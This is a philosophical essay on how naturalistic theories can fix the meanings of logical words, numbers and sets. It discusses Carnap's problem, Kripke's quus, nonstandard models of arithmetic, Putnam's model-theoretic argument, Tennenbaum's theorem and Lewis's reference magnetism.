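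This works only if rejecting a sentence is different from accepting its negation. Otherwise the new rule would be the old inference from "not-A" and "not-B" to "not-(A or B)", which the deviant valuations already satisfy. Murzi and Topey call the claim that they differ an empirical assumption and doubt that the evidence supports it. But it is the right kind of assumption for a naturalist, because psychologists could investigate whether people can reject a claim without thinking a negative thought. The theorist must also explain what makes it correct to reject only falsehoods, though she needs a similar explanation for accepting truths.

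An argument with several conclusions is valid if at least one of them is true whenever all the premises are. The argument from "A or B" to the two conclusions A and B is valid on the ordinary meaning of "or". It fails on the dry-day valuation, where "It is raining or it is not raining" is true but both conclusions are false. *Rules and Meaning in Quantum Mechanics* (2023) explains that requiring arguments of this form to be valid therefore restores the usual truth table for "or".

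Murzi and Topey object that people never argue in this way, since an ordinary argument has at most one conclusion. A defender might point to a mathematician who lists the cases that remain open. But to treat her list as alternatives rather than several claims, she has to understand that at least one item holds, which is what "or" means. The logician Alonzo Church complained in a 1944 review that Carnap's additions were a concealed use of semantics. His complaint seems fair when applied to arguments with several conclusions, unless a theorist can describe, without using "or", some behaviour that amounts to offering alternatives.

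### Compositionality

Church wanted logicians to state their semantic assumptions openly. Bonnay and Westerståhl (2016) do so in *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem*. They keep the ordinary rules of inference and limit the possible meanings in advance. Their main assumption is *compositionality*, which here implies that the truth value of "A or B" depends only on the truth values of A and B. They also assume that at least one sentence is false.

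Suppose F is a false sentence. Since F follows from "F or F", that sentence must be false too. By compositionality, every "or" sentence with two false parts is then false, which completes the truth table. The truth table for "not" can then be derived. "F or not-F" is provable and therefore true, so at least one of its parts must be true. Since F is false, "not-F" is true. The negation of a true sentence must be false, because otherwise every sentence, including F, would follow from two true sentences.

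The usual argument for compositionality is that people understand new sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine its meaning. The derivation needs something stronger, that the truth values of the parts determine the truth value of the whole. People understand new sentences containing "because", but the truth values of "The road is wet" and "It rained" do not settle whether the road is wet because it rained. Whether a sentence is provable likewise depends on the meanings of its parts and not just on their truth values. A speaker who used "or" in Carnap's deviant way could therefore still understand new sentences. *Carnap's problem for intuitionistic propositional logic* (2022) accordingly says that compositionality excludes the deviant meanings relative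 to the usual two-valued semantics.

Murzi and Topey object that an inferentialist must justify any limit on possible meanings by what people do when they reason. A naturalist who isn't an inferentialist could accept such a limit if something else explained it, such as how brains combine symbols. But the explanation would have to show that the truth of an "or" sentence depends only on whether its parts are true, unlike the truth of a "because" sentence.

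### Rules that take arguments as inputs

Murzi and Topey instead re-examine rules such as reasoning by cases, which derive a new argument from other arguments. Following the logician James Garson, they distinguish two standards for such rules. An argument *fails* on a valuation if its premises are true and its conclusion is false.

- A rule is *globally valid* if, whenever its input arguments fail on none of the valuations, its output argument fails on none of them.
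- A rule is *locally valid* if, on each valuation taken separately, the output argument does not fail unless an input does.

On the dry-day valuation, "It is raining" and "It is not raining" are both false, so the argument from either one to "It is snowing" does not fail. The argument from "It is raining or it is not raining" to "It is snowing" does fail, so reasoning by cases is not locally valid there. Garson proved that if the classical rules are locally valid and at least one sentence is false, the logical words have their ordinary truth tables. Murzi and Topey do without the second condition by treating the sign for a contradiction as a mark that the reasoning has reached a dead end, not as a sentence that could be true.

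Garson preferred global validity, which gives "or", "not" and "if" the meanings they have in *intuitionistic* logic, where "p or not-p" is not always provable. Murzi and Topey's *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?* defends the local standard on the ground that it extends the ordinary idea that a good inference preserves truth. Their earlier paper also argues that people find some arguments compelling on condition that they find others compelling.

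That is true, but a person applies reasoning by cases only to arguments she accepts. She never accepts the argument from rain to snow, even on a dry day, when it happens not to fail, so nothing she does shows that the rule must be safe in such cases. Theorists who use local and global validity can therefore agree about all of her dispositions but assign her different meanings. Every theory of content needs some principle that connects facts about a thinker with what she means, as Peacocke's did. But the naturalist still needs a reason to choose the local standard other than that it gives the expected truth tables.

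### "Every" and things without names

The elimination rule for "every" allows someone to infer "c is F" from "Everything is F", for any name "c". The introduction rule allows someone to conclude that everything is F if they have shown that x is F without assuming anything about x.

Suppose that people have named all dogs except one stray, which nobody will ever meet or describe, and that "every" covers everything except the stray. "Every dog has a name" is then true. The elimination rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood, because each name stands for something that "every" covers. The introduction rule doesn't either, so long as "x" has the same restricted range. A speaker would make the same inferences if "every" covered all dogs.

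Local validity does not help, because Murzi and Topey prove only that the rules make "every" cover some part of what there is, including everything that has a name. This is the problem of Peacocke's reduced content again, where the forager's EVERY covers only the mushrooms that affect her.

Bonnay and Westerståhl add the assumption that logic is topic-neutral, so the meaning of a logical word should stay the same if any things in the world change places. If the stray changes places with a dog called Rex, the range of the restricted "every" changes, because it now covers the stray and leaves out Rex. Only a range that includes everything or nothing stays the same under every such exchange. The rules exclude the empty range, since it would make "Everything is distinct from itself" true. Murzi and Topey think the assumption is correct but ask what in people's use of "every" makes it so.

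They take their answer from Vann McGee, who argued that the rules of logic are *open-ended*. People did not come to accept the elimination rule by checking it against each English word, and they don't recheck it when someone coins a new one. Suppose someone names the stray "Bo". If "every" does not cover Bo, "Everything is distinct from Bo" is true. The elimination rule then yields "Bo is distinct from Bo", which is false. So if the rule remains valid when the language grows, "every" must already have covered Bo.

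McGee's own argument relied on a stronger principle, which implies that for any class of valuations that respect the rules, some possible language has a sentence true on exactly those valuations. Constantin Brîncuş found a counterexample, the class of valuations on which neither "It is raining" nor "It is not raining" is true. This class includes the valuation on which only provable sentences are true. Any sentence true on that valuation is provable, so it is also true on ordinary valuations, which are outside the class. Murzi and Topey assume only that each thing has a name in some possible language.

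Hartry Field objected that a related argument of McGee's about arithmetic relies on a mysterious future ability to name abstract things. Murzi and Topey reply that nobody needs to be able to speak the language enlarged with such names. A bathroom mirror is disposed to shatter if struck on Mars, even if there is no way to get it there. Similarly, a person who responds only to the form of sentences would apply the elimination rule whatever the names in them stood for. This reply is more convincing than the claim that people are disposed to add inaccessible numbers, since each unnamed thing needs only one short name.

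The argument also assumes that naming Bo leaves the range of "every" unchanged. Suppose that "every" always covers just the things people can name or describe. Then it excludes Bo before anyone names him and includes him afterwards, and the elimination rule is safe at both times. Murzi and Topey could answer that learning a dog's name doesn't change what a person means by "every". That is plausible, but it is a claim about meaning, and the person's inferences are consistent with the meaning changing or staying the same. Some philosophers would instead answer that an unrestricted "every" is the more natural candidate for the word's meaning.

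Carnap also considered a stranger meaning, on which "Everything is F" is true if everything is F and some unrelated claim holds, such as that Vienna is a city. Brîncuş argues that the introduction rule is still valid on this meaning if we take the additional claim to be true. Murzi and Topey answer that a theorist cannot hold the facts fixed while changing the meaning. If the additional claim might be false, there are cases in which x is F whatever x is, but "Everything is F" is false, so the rule is not valid. If the claim is always true, adding it never changes the truth value of any sentence.

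### Following modus ponens

All these accounts assume that there is a fact about which rules a person follows. The elimination rule for "if", called *modus ponens*, is to infer q from p and "if p then q". *Blind Reasoning* gives an example in which Boghossian believes that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He sees from a calendar that today is the 20th and concludes that she is playing.

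Knowing that modus ponens is valid does not explain why he is entitled to this conclusion, because to apply that knowledge he would have to reason that all inferences of this form are valid, that this inference has the form, and that it is therefore valid, which uses modus ponens again. Lewis Carroll published a version of this regress in 1895. Boghossian concludes that some inferences must be *blind*, meaning that people can properly make them without knowing anything about the rule. He suggests that people are entitled to infer blindly by modus ponens because being disposed to do so is part of having the concept "if". Schechter and Enoch, in *Meaning and Justification*, deny that facts about having concepts can be the fundamental justification for using the rule.

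Timothy Williamson has objected that someone can refuse to use a basic rule of inference and still fully understand the word it governs. In 1985, for example, McGee published a proposed counterexample to modus ponens, but it would be odd to say that he did not understand "if". Murzi and Topey reject the objection, allowing that other factors can override a disposition to use a rule. A philosopher who doubts modus ponens in her study may still use it to work out which day a concert is on.

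The quus case showed that someone can conform to a rule without following it. Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, gives the example of a rule to answer every email immediately. Someone follows this rule only if she has in some way accepted it, and her accepting it explains why she answers and gives her a reason to. Accepting the email rule may be a matter of having a general intention. A naturalist cannot say the same of modus ponens, because intentions already have content. The thinker would also have to infer what the intention required in each case. Broome (2012) agrees with Boghossian that if rule-following is to explain reasoning, some rule-following must not involve reasoning.

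The alternative is that accepting a rule does not consist in any state with content. Boghossian thinks this view is also vulnerable to arguments like Kripke's. He calls the result an antinomy, because people must be able to follow rules and yet no account of how they do so seems possible. He allows that a calculator follows the rule for addition in a weaker sense, since its program explains its answers without giving it reasons. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's naturalistic account of inference resembles this weaker kind of rule-following. On their account, rules built into the structure of the mind guide the steps from one thought to the next.

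The weaker sense may be enough for a theory of content, but there still has to be a fact about which rule the mind contains. A sceptic can describe a rule that matches modus ponens except that it permits no inference from sentences too long for anyone to read. The defence of column addition applies here too, but it has the same weakness, because the theorist has to treat a breakdown as an interruption and not as part of the rule.

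This matters less for "and" and "or" than for "+". If each word stands for one operation on truth values, short sentences are enough to settle all four cases in its truth table, and the same table then applies to sentences too long for anyone to finish reading. No small set of sums settles addition in this way. But Bonnay and Westerståhl had to assume compositionality, the condition that each word stands for one such operation, and a disposition limited to short sentences does not establish it.

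## Axioms and the meaning of number and set

No finite list of sums settles what "+" means, but two short equations cover every sum at once. Write S(x) for the next number after x, so that S(56) is 57. The equations are:

- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)

Mathematicians call these the *recursion equations* for addition, because they reduce each sum to a smaller one. For 2 + 3, the equation for S gives S(2 + 2), then S(S(2 + 1)), then S(S(S(2 + 0))). The equation for 0 turns 2 + 0 into 2, which leaves S(S(S(2))), the third number after 2, which is 5.

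Quus violates the equation for S because 56 quus 57 is 5, where the equation requires 113. It also violates the equation for 0 because 57 quus 0 is 5, where the equation requires 57. Any function that satisfies both equations for every number agrees with addition everywhere, since the equations fix its value for x and 0, then for x and 1, and so on. A person who accepts the equations therefore seems to have excluded all the sceptic's functions, even those that differ from addition only for inaccessible numbers.

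### "Next" and "every number"

The sceptic can agree with all of this and ask what the person means by "next" and "every number". Suppose "next" stands for a function that takes each number to the one after it, except for one inaccessible number, which it takes back to 0. The operation that obeys both equations then also loops back to 0. This is Jan's number system with a much longer list, and her sums obey both equations.

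Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, excludes such loops with the axiom that 0 does not come next after any number. The sceptic can answer that the person's "every" and "any" leave out the number from which the loop returns to 0. But the person also accepts that every number has a next number, and on the sceptic's reading this is false, because the last number that "every" covers has no next number in that range. If "every" covers the same things in all her sentences, the sceptic has to give up the loop.

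Peano arithmetic entails every correct sum, however long. So if the logical words have their ordinary meanings, any interpretation of "0", "S" and "+" that makes the axioms true also makes "68 + 57 = 125" true and "68 + 57 = 5" false. This reduces the theorist's problem from a doubt about infinitely many sums to a doubt about what a few logical words mean.

That doubt remains, because Carnap showed that rules of inference alone do not give the logical words their ordinary meanings, and because nobody can reason with sentences too long to read. The theorist also needs a principle, like Peacocke's, that connects a person with a meaning. Here the principle would be that a person's words stand for something that makes her axioms true.

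### Numbers beyond every numeral

Even if the logical words have their ordinary meanings, the longer series, which obeys the same axioms as the ordinary numbers but has extra elements, is still a rival interpretation.

Peano arithmetic includes a principle of *induction*. If 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. In *first-order* logic, "every" covers individual things, such as numbers, but not sets or properties of them. Induction therefore takes the form of infinitely many axioms, one for each property that the language of arithmetic can express.

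We can find a longer series by adding to the axioms a new name, c, and the sentences "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 2" and so on for every numeral. No contradiction follows. A proof has finitely many lines, so it uses only some of the new sentences, perhaps as far as "c is greater than 1,000,000". If c named 1,000,001, everything the proof assumed would be true, and truths do not lead to a contradiction. Gödel proved that any first-order theory free of contradiction is true of some structure. Some structure therefore satisfies all the axioms and contains a thing greater than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. Logicians call such a structure a *nonstandard model* of arithmetic.

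A model that contains the new element c must contain others too. Every number except 0 comes right after another number, so there is a c − 1, a c − 2 and so on, and none of these is an ordinary number. The number 2c exceeds c by more than any ordinary number. Either c or c + 1 is even, so there is also a number about half as large as c, and it too is greater than every ordinary number. Addition obeys both recursion equations for all numbers in the model.

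A model is *countable* if someone could in principle list its members as first, second, third and so on. *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013) reports that there are as many countable nonstandard models as real numbers (the numbers with endless decimal expansions). Induction does not exclude them, because in these models no formula of arithmetic applies to exactly the ordinary numbers.

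The extra elements do not affect everyday sums, but they do affect general claims. Gödel showed how to code proofs as numbers, so that "No number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms" becomes a claim about numbers. He also showed that if the axioms are consistent, they do not entail this claim. The claim is then true of the ordinary numbers but false in some nonstandard model, where an extra element satisfies the arithmetical definition of such a code. If nothing determines which series people mean by "the numbers", it is also unsettled whether some claims like this are true.

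### Putnam's argument

In *Models and Reality* (1980), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used results of this kind to raise a problem for nearly all meaning. He relied on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, by which any first-order theory true of some structure is also true of a countable one.

Putnam considered two things that might single out the interpretation people intend. *Theoretical constraints* are the sentences people accept, which he allowed to include all of an ideal science. *Operational constraints* come from observation and measurement, and he supposed that people had the correct value of every measurable quantity at every point of space and time with rational coordinates. A countable model can still satisfy both kinds of constraint, although people take themselves to be talking about uncountably many real numbers and sets. Putnam asked what understanding could be, for a naturalist,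 beyond the way people use their language. If it is nothing more, people's understanding does not single out the intended model either.

Putnam argued that appealing to causes to connect words with things is "just adding more theory". The unintended model also interprets the causal theorist's words, including "cause", in a way that makes the theorist's sentences true.

Many philosophers have rejected this answer, and *Structure and Categoricity* (Button and Walsh 2015) explains why. Suppose there are exactly as many cats as cherries, and someone proposes that "cat" refers to cherries, with matching changes to every other word. People's use of "cat" is causally linked to cats, not cherries. If such links in fact determine reference, the proposal is wrong, however the word "cause" might be reinterpreted. David Lewis similarly replied that some candidates are objectively better suited to be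 meant than others, a view that needs separate treatment.

Button and Walsh add that this defence is harder to use for mathematics, because it is much less obvious what could connect "27" with 27. Putnam's charge is therefore fair against a reply that relies on a mathematical idea whose meaning is in question, such as "all sets" or "finite", but not against one that relies on a natural fact, which holds however people describe it.

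*A metasemantic challenge for mathematical determinacy* (Warren and Waxman 2016) proposes two conditions that help to separate these cases. An explanation of what mathematical words mean must not rely essentially on abstract objects, and it must not credit people with powers that go beyond computation. If, as the second condition suggests, a computer could in principle simulate everything people do, it could also list whatever arithmetical sentences their practice commits them to. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent list of that kind leaves some arithmetical sentences undecided.

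Putnam's own answer was that people understand a mathematical sentence by knowing how to verify it, not by connecting it with a model. He thought that either the use of a language already fixes its interpretation or nothing can. A naturalist should welcome this account because it relies on procedures. But a procedure for checking sums is a rule, and for any such rule the sceptic can describe another that gives the same result in every case anyone will ever reach. Putnam also accepted that some mathematical questions might have no answer independent of people's interests and decisions.

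### Axioms about all sets of numbers

The simplest way to exclude c is to strengthen induction to a *second-order* axiom, which covers sets of numbers as well as numbers. The axiom requires that any set that contains 0, and the next number after each of its members, contains every number. The set of ordinary numbers is such a set, so no number can be outside it.

In 1888 the mathematician Richard Dedekind proved that any two series that obey the second-order axioms have the same structure. The proof pairs the zero of one series with the zero of the other, then the next number in one with the next number in the other, and so on. Zero has a partner, and if a number has a partner, so does the next number, so by the strengthened induction axiom every number has a partner. Axioms are *categorical* when all their models have the same structure.

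Dedekind's theorem applies only if "any set of numbers" covers every set of numbers. The logician Leon Henkin described models in which it covers only some of them. In a nonstandard Henkin model, the collection of ordinary numbers is not among the sets that the axiom covers, so the axiom is true even though the model still contains c.

The rules for reasoning about sets are also valid in Henkin's models, so a person's inferences fit both interpretations. The theorist might use set theory to define the intended models as those that include every set of numbers, but set theory has nonstandard models too. Picollo and Waxman (2023), in *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics*, conclude that a naturalist cannot exclude Henkin's models this way. Putnam's charge seems fair here, since the reply depends on a mathematical idea, "all sets of numbers", that is at least as hard to explain as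 "number".

Button and Walsh find a similar weakness in smaller additions to first-order logic. A theorist might treat "finitely many" as a logical word and add that every number has only finitely many numbers below it, but she would then have to explain what makes "finitely many" mean finitely many. Or she might allow an infinitely long sentence, "Every number is 0, or 1, or 2, and so on", but understanding it requires knowing how "and so on" continues, which amounts to knowing the series of numbers. Goodsell (2021), in *Arithmetic is Determinate*, derives the determinacy of arithmetic in a logic with plural expressions and words for possibility, and a naturalist would have to ask what gives those words their meanings.

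The sceptic faces a difficulty too. Formulas of first-order logic can be of any finite length, so anyone who uses the theory of such formulas already relies on the idea of a finite number. Timothy Bays and others have made this point against Putnam. It is a strong objection to the conclusion that people have no definite idea of "finite", but a naturalist can agree that they have one and still be unable to explain where it comes from.

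### Induction for words nobody has coined yet

McGee's idea that people accept rules in an open-ended way also applies to induction. He and Charles Parsons have proposed that people are prepared to use induction for any property they may later come to express. If someone introduced a word that applied only to 0, 1, 2 and the other ordinary numbers, induction would show that every number was ordinary, and c would be impossible.

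People are probably ready to extend a rule to new words, and that readiness is a natural fact about them. But the argument also needs the new word to be possible. In the parallel argument about "every", someone only had to name a stray dog. Here someone would have to coin a word that applied to exactly the ordinary numbers, and a naturalist would have to say which facts about its users kept it from applying to c. If such facts were available, they could explain the meaning of "number" directly. Warren and Waxman also report the criticism that open-ended induction is equivalent to a part of second-order logic, and so can hardly settle more than second-order logic does.

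Parsons used the idea differently, in a story about two people, Kurt and Michael. Each has his own words for "number", "zero" and "next", and each learns the other's words and applies induction to them. Kurt pairs his zero with Michael's, then pairs the next number in his series with the next in Michael's, and so on. Since his zero has a partner, and the next number has one whenever a number does, Kurt concludes by induction that all his numbers have partners. Michael reasons in the same way about his own numbers. If Kurt's series had extra elements and Michael's did not, "has a partner" would be true of only some of Kurt's numbers, and Kurt's induction would fail.

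Button and Walsh call a theorem of this kind *internal*, because Kurt and Michael can prove it without discussing which models their words have. Jouko Väänänen and Tong Wang have published a simple version of the proof. A computer could check its finitely many steps, so this reply relies on nothing that a naturalist should object to. But the proof does not rule out extra elements in either series, because the sceptic can interpret both men as talking about the same nonstandard series and every line will still be true.

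In later work, Button and Walsh explore the view that internal theorems are enough. For each arithmetical sentence, Kurt can prove that either it holds in every series that obeys the axioms or its negation does. Button and Walsh call this property *intolerance*, according to *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2022). If a sentence is determinately true when it holds in all such series, then each arithmetical sentence seems to be determinately true or determinately false.

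Picollo and Waxman disagree. Take a sentence R that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Kurt can prove that either R holds in all the series or its negation does, but he cannot prove which. If R were determinately true, something would have to explain why, and on this view only facts about what people can prove could explain it. The same applies if R were determinately false.

Vague words show how such a case could arise. On some theories of vagueness, it is definitely the case that some exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, although no particular number definitely does. Picollo and Waxman therefore allow that internal categoricity shows that there is only one structure of numbers, but deny that it gives every claim about that structure a truth value. The theorem does explain why Kurt and Michael can treat each other's results as their own, which a naturalist wants to explain.

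### Tennenbaum's theorem

Nonstandard models have a feature that seems to set them apart from anything people could mean. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that if each member of a countable nonstandard model is labelled with its own ordinary numeral, no computer program can take the labels of any two members and find the label of their sum. The same holds for multiplication.

The proof uses numbers as codes for sets. The number 10 is 2 × 5, so it can stand for the set containing 2 and 5. In a nonstandard model, a single extra element d can code an infinite set of ordinary primes, those that divide it. Some such d codes a set that no program can decide, but a program that could add in the model would be able to decide it. To test whether 5 divides d, the program would search for an element q such that q + q + q + q + q equals d or falls short of it by 1, 2, 3 or 4. The search must succeed,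 because the axioms guarantee that every number leaves one of the remainders 0 to 4 when divided by 5. The remainder shows whether 5 divides d, and the same method works for every other prime. This contradicts the choice of d, so no program can add in the model.

People add by following a method, so a theorist might require "+" to stand for a computable function. Tennenbaum's theorem would then exclude every countable nonstandard model. Button and Walsh object that the theorist needs an idea of computability that does not depend on arithmetic. A computation has to finish after finitely many steps, and "finitely many" is the idea she was trying to secure. *Searching through the reals* (2015) spells out the dependence, noting that the theorem concerns whether one can compute the model's operations from those of the standard numbers.

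The theorist might answer that adding is a physical process, which doesn't depend on what the word "computable" means. This answer is good but incomplete, because people add only ordinary numerals, and every nonstandard model gives the usual results for those. To exclude such models, "+" would have to stand for a function that is computable for everything "number" covers, and nothing in how people add ensures this for numbers they never add.

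Tennenbaum's theorem also depends on the choice of vocabulary. Maia's *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem* (2026) discusses a theory, constructed by Fedor Pakhomov, that has a computable nonstandard model. This theory is equivalent to Peano arithmetic but uses different basic terms, and each theory can define the other's terms. So a theorist who relies on Tennenbaum's theorem must also explain why addition and multiplication are the operations that have to be computable.

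*An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) instead works in a system whose functions all count as computable, so the theorem can be stated without mentioning computability. This simplifies the proof, but it does not help to explain how people come to mean the natural numbers, because the system comes with its own.

### Using time to define "finite"

Hartry Field tried to use the physical world to fix the meaning of "finite". On Warren and Waxman's account, his proposal concerns sets of events that have an earliest and a latest member, and in which any two events are at least one second apart. Field assumes that time goes on forever, so there is no limit to how many events such a set could have. He also assumes that no two events are infinitely far apart in time, so each such set has only finitely many members. People can then say that there are finitely many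 things of some kind when they can pair those things with the events in such a set. They add the axiom that every number has only finitely many numbers below it.

For the new axiom to be true, the numbers below c would have to pair one-to-one with events that are at least a second apart and fall between a first event and a last. There are infinitely many numbers below c, but only finitely many such events can occur between any two events in real time. So c is impossible. The sceptic cannot avoid this by reinterpreting "set" to leave some sets out, because any remaining set of events is still a set of real events in real time.

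The argument requires "event", "earlier" and "one second" to keep their ordinary meanings. One could define a *shrinking second*, which lasts as long as a second until some date after all clocks have stopped. After that date, each shrinking second is half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into two ordinary seconds. Nobody's use of clocks rules out the interpretation on which "second" means shrinking second. But the laws of physics hold for equal durations and would become very strange if stated in shrinking seconds, so a naturalist has more to appeal to in answering the sceptic here than in explaining why "+" means plus rather than quus.

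*Comments on a paper by Hartry Field*, from a 1998 mailing-list discussion, objects that "finite sequence" is just as indeterminate when the sequence consists of events. But Field's argument depends on what time is actually like, not on anybody's prior understanding of "finite". In *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"* (1998), Field explained that he was writing for people who already believe that "finite" is determinate and are puzzled about how it could be. He agreed that his argument would not change the mind of someone convinced of the opposite.

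Parsons doubted that physical concepts could succeed where mathematical ones fail, since physicists develop the relevant concepts together with advanced mathematics. One can reply that causal connections help fix what physical concepts refer to. A more serious worry is that the proposal depends on cosmology. It implies that if time comes to an end, "finite" has no definite meaning, even though mathematicians' practice would be the same. Euclid had no such theory of time, yet he presumably meant the ordinary numbers when he proved that there is no largest prime. Field himself had doubts, but wrote that he did not know "any other way to secure determinacy".

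### An inference with infinitely many premises

The *omega rule* allows someone to infer that every number has a property from the infinitely many premises that 0 has it, 1 has it, 2 has it, and so on. Adding this rule makes even a weak theory of arithmetic complete, meaning that the theory can prove or refute every arithmetical sentence.

Most philosophers think people cannot follow the rule, because nobody can go through infinitely many premises. Warren and Waxman reported this view in 2016 and thought using the rule would probably require powers beyond computation. Some physicists and philosophers take seriously the idea of a computer that finishes infinitely many steps in a finite time, but Warren and Waxman argue in *Supertasks and arithmetical truth* (2019) that such a computer would do nothing to explain why arithmetic is determinate.

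Warren argues in *Infinite Reasoning* (2020) that people can follow infinite rules. On his account, they can infer conclusions from infinitely many premises without writing out infinitely long proofs, and this would not give them powers beyond computation. On this sort of view, a person might follow the omega rule if she were disposed to accept each premise when presented with it, and if her disposition to accept all of them led her to the general conclusion.

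If she can do this, the reply relies only on dispositions, which are natural facts. But the premise for an inaccessible number is too long for her to consider, so she is not disposed to accept it in the usual sense. Her dispositions also fit a rule with fewer premises, which allows her to draw the general conclusion from the premises for numbers below some inaccessible limit. Warren could appeal to composite dispositions, as he did for very long sums. The omega rule would then be about as secure as the column method, whose weak point was the instruction to carry on until no digits remain.

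### Sets

Of the replies about numbers, only Field's and the appeal to internal categoricity clearly rely on natural facts alone. Field's reply depends on uncertain claims about cosmology, and the appeal to internal categoricity leaves undecided sentences without a truth value. Neither reply works as well for sets.

The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers are *uncountable*, which means that no list, even an endless one, contains them all. This result is a theorem of set theory, yet by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem set theory has a countable model if it has a model at all. Thoralf Skolem pointed out and resolved this apparent paradox in 1922. Gaifman (2004), in *Non-standard models in a broader perspective*, explains that a set counts as uncountable in a model when the model contains no one-to-one pairing of the set's members with whole numbers. Such a pairing may still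 exist outside the model. "The real numbers are uncountable" is therefore true in the countable model, but "uncountable" does not have its usual mathematical meaning there.

Second-order axioms again do better, if "all sets" has a definite meaning. Mathematicians often picture sets as forming in stages, where each stage contains all the sets formed from members of earlier stages. In 1930 Ernst Zermelo proved that any two models of the second-order axioms agree at every stage that both reach, although one may continue further than the other.

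This bears on the *continuum hypothesis*, the claim that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of all real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they neither refute nor prove the hypothesis. It concerns only sets from early stages, so it is true in all of Zermelo's models or false in all of them. Georg Kreisel argued in 1967 that it therefore has a definite truth value, even if nobody knows which. His argument assumes that every model contains all sets of real numbers at the relevant stage, but a person's use of "all sets" does not guarantee this any more than her use of "all sets of numbers" did.

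The axioms of set theory do not decide the continuum hypothesis, but that is not enough to show that it is indeterminate. Warren and Waxman point out that Peano arithmetic also leaves some sentences undecided, and hardly anyone thinks arithmetic is indeterminate for that reason alone. The difference between arithmetic and set theory must therefore lie in what else could settle the undecided sentences. For numbers, a naturalist can point to counting, the column method and perhaps time. Extending an account like Field's to uncountable sets would require much stronger assumptions about the universe, which Warren and Waxman find implausible.

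McGee has an internal theorem that goes beyond Zermelo's. It covers set theories that also allow sets of ordinary things, such as apples, and that include a set of everything that is not itself a set. Any two such theories agree about all sets built from the empty set alone, provided that "everything" is unrestricted in both. Because the theorem is internal, it shows only that set theorists who share these axioms cannot both be right when they disagree, not that there is a fact about which of them is right.

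Putnam used another undecided axiom to argue that people's practice might not settle which sets they mean. Gödel's *axiom of constructibility* restricts sets to those that can be defined stage by stage from earlier ones. Gödel came to believe that it is false. Putnam proved that it is true in some models that contain the correct result of every measurement anyone could make. If only accepted theory and measurement determine which sets people mean, nothing rules out such a model. He also imagined an extraterrestrial species with advanced mathematics that rejects the axiom of choice, which allows mathematicians to pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking. He thought it would be wrong to say that the extraterrestrials had simply made a mistake.

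Some mathematicians have reached a similar view without starting from naturalism. Andrzej Mostowski compared set theory with group theory, which describes many different structures rather than one in particular, and Joel David Hamkins has more recently defended the view that there are many universes of sets. Daniel Isaacson's position is more limited. He accepts Kreisel's conclusion about the continuum hypothesis but thinks it is indeterminate how far the stages continue.

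A naturalist can accept that "set" is partly indeterminate without giving up much that mathematicians have proved. Cantor's theorem is true on every interpretation that respects the axioms, and a mathematician who needs the continuum hypothesis can state it as an assumption. Finite sets are a separate case because, as Maia notes, Peano arithmetic is equivalent to a suitable theory of finite sets, with each able to define the other's terms. An account of what people mean by "number" would therefore also cover sets such as {∅, {∅}}. Indeterminacy is a bigger problem for the idea that set theory is the foundation of mathematics. Mostowski worried that if there are many set theories, only what they have in common could serve as that foundation, and this may not be enough to support the rest of mathematics.

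## Whether addition is a more natural meaning than its rivals

Several answers to Kripke's sceptic depend on a distinction between simple and contrived rules. Millikan needed it to exclude the quoverfly rule, and the computer model of number learning reached the ordinary number series because it favoured short definitions. Neither explains what makes addition simple and quus contrived, except by choosing certain terms as basic. The sceptic can reverse that choice by treating quus as basic and defining addition from it.

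The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that share them really are alike. Green is more natural than *grue*, a property Nelson Goodman invented. A thing is grue if it is either green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, philosophers who use this notion take it to be objective, so that green would have been more natural than grue even if there had never been intelligent life.

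Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, used this idea to answer Putnam's argument that theory and observation leave the meanings of words undetermined. He agreed that people cannot settle those meanings by saying or thinking something more, since Putnam could reinterpret that too. But he thought that reference depends on the things available to be referred to as well as on the speakers. Among interpretations that fit the way people use their words, the correct one is the one that assigns more natural meanings. His example compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped portion of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is a much better candidate for reference because density and chemical composition change abruptly at his boundaries. Philosophers now call this view *reference magnetism*.

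Schwarz, in *Reference Magnetism*, distinguishes a weak version of the appeal to naturalness, on which naturalness only breaks ties between meanings that fit use equally well, from an intermediate version, on which it can outweigh some misfit with use. The weak version is enough to favor addition over quus. The intermediate version would also help with the woman who forgets to carry, because addition is more natural than the odd function that better fits her answers. But it can also give implausible results. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, imagines someone who introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If naturalness could outweigh use, the word might mean only members of the Bush administration, without anyone knowing it.

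### Adding and quadding

Numbers have no density or chemical composition, so it isn't obvious how Lewis's idea applies to them. He discussed Kripke's puzzle, but in terms of what a person intends to do. On his account, we interpret someone by assigning her beliefs and desires that fit her evidence and her behaviour. Many perverse assignments fit equally well. One of them might be that she wants a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Lewis excluded such assignments by a principle of charity, under which we credit people with reasonable attitudes and therefore with fairly natural ones.

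The same principle favours adding. Lewis held that any two cases of adding have something in common that two cases of quadding may lack, because quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Someone whose states fit both therefore intends to add. She could intend to quadd, but she would have to go out of her way, perhaps by deciding to start quadding tomorrow. The sceptic found nothing in the person that favours plus. Lewis replied that if nothing in her favours either meaning, she means plus, since addition "can win by default".

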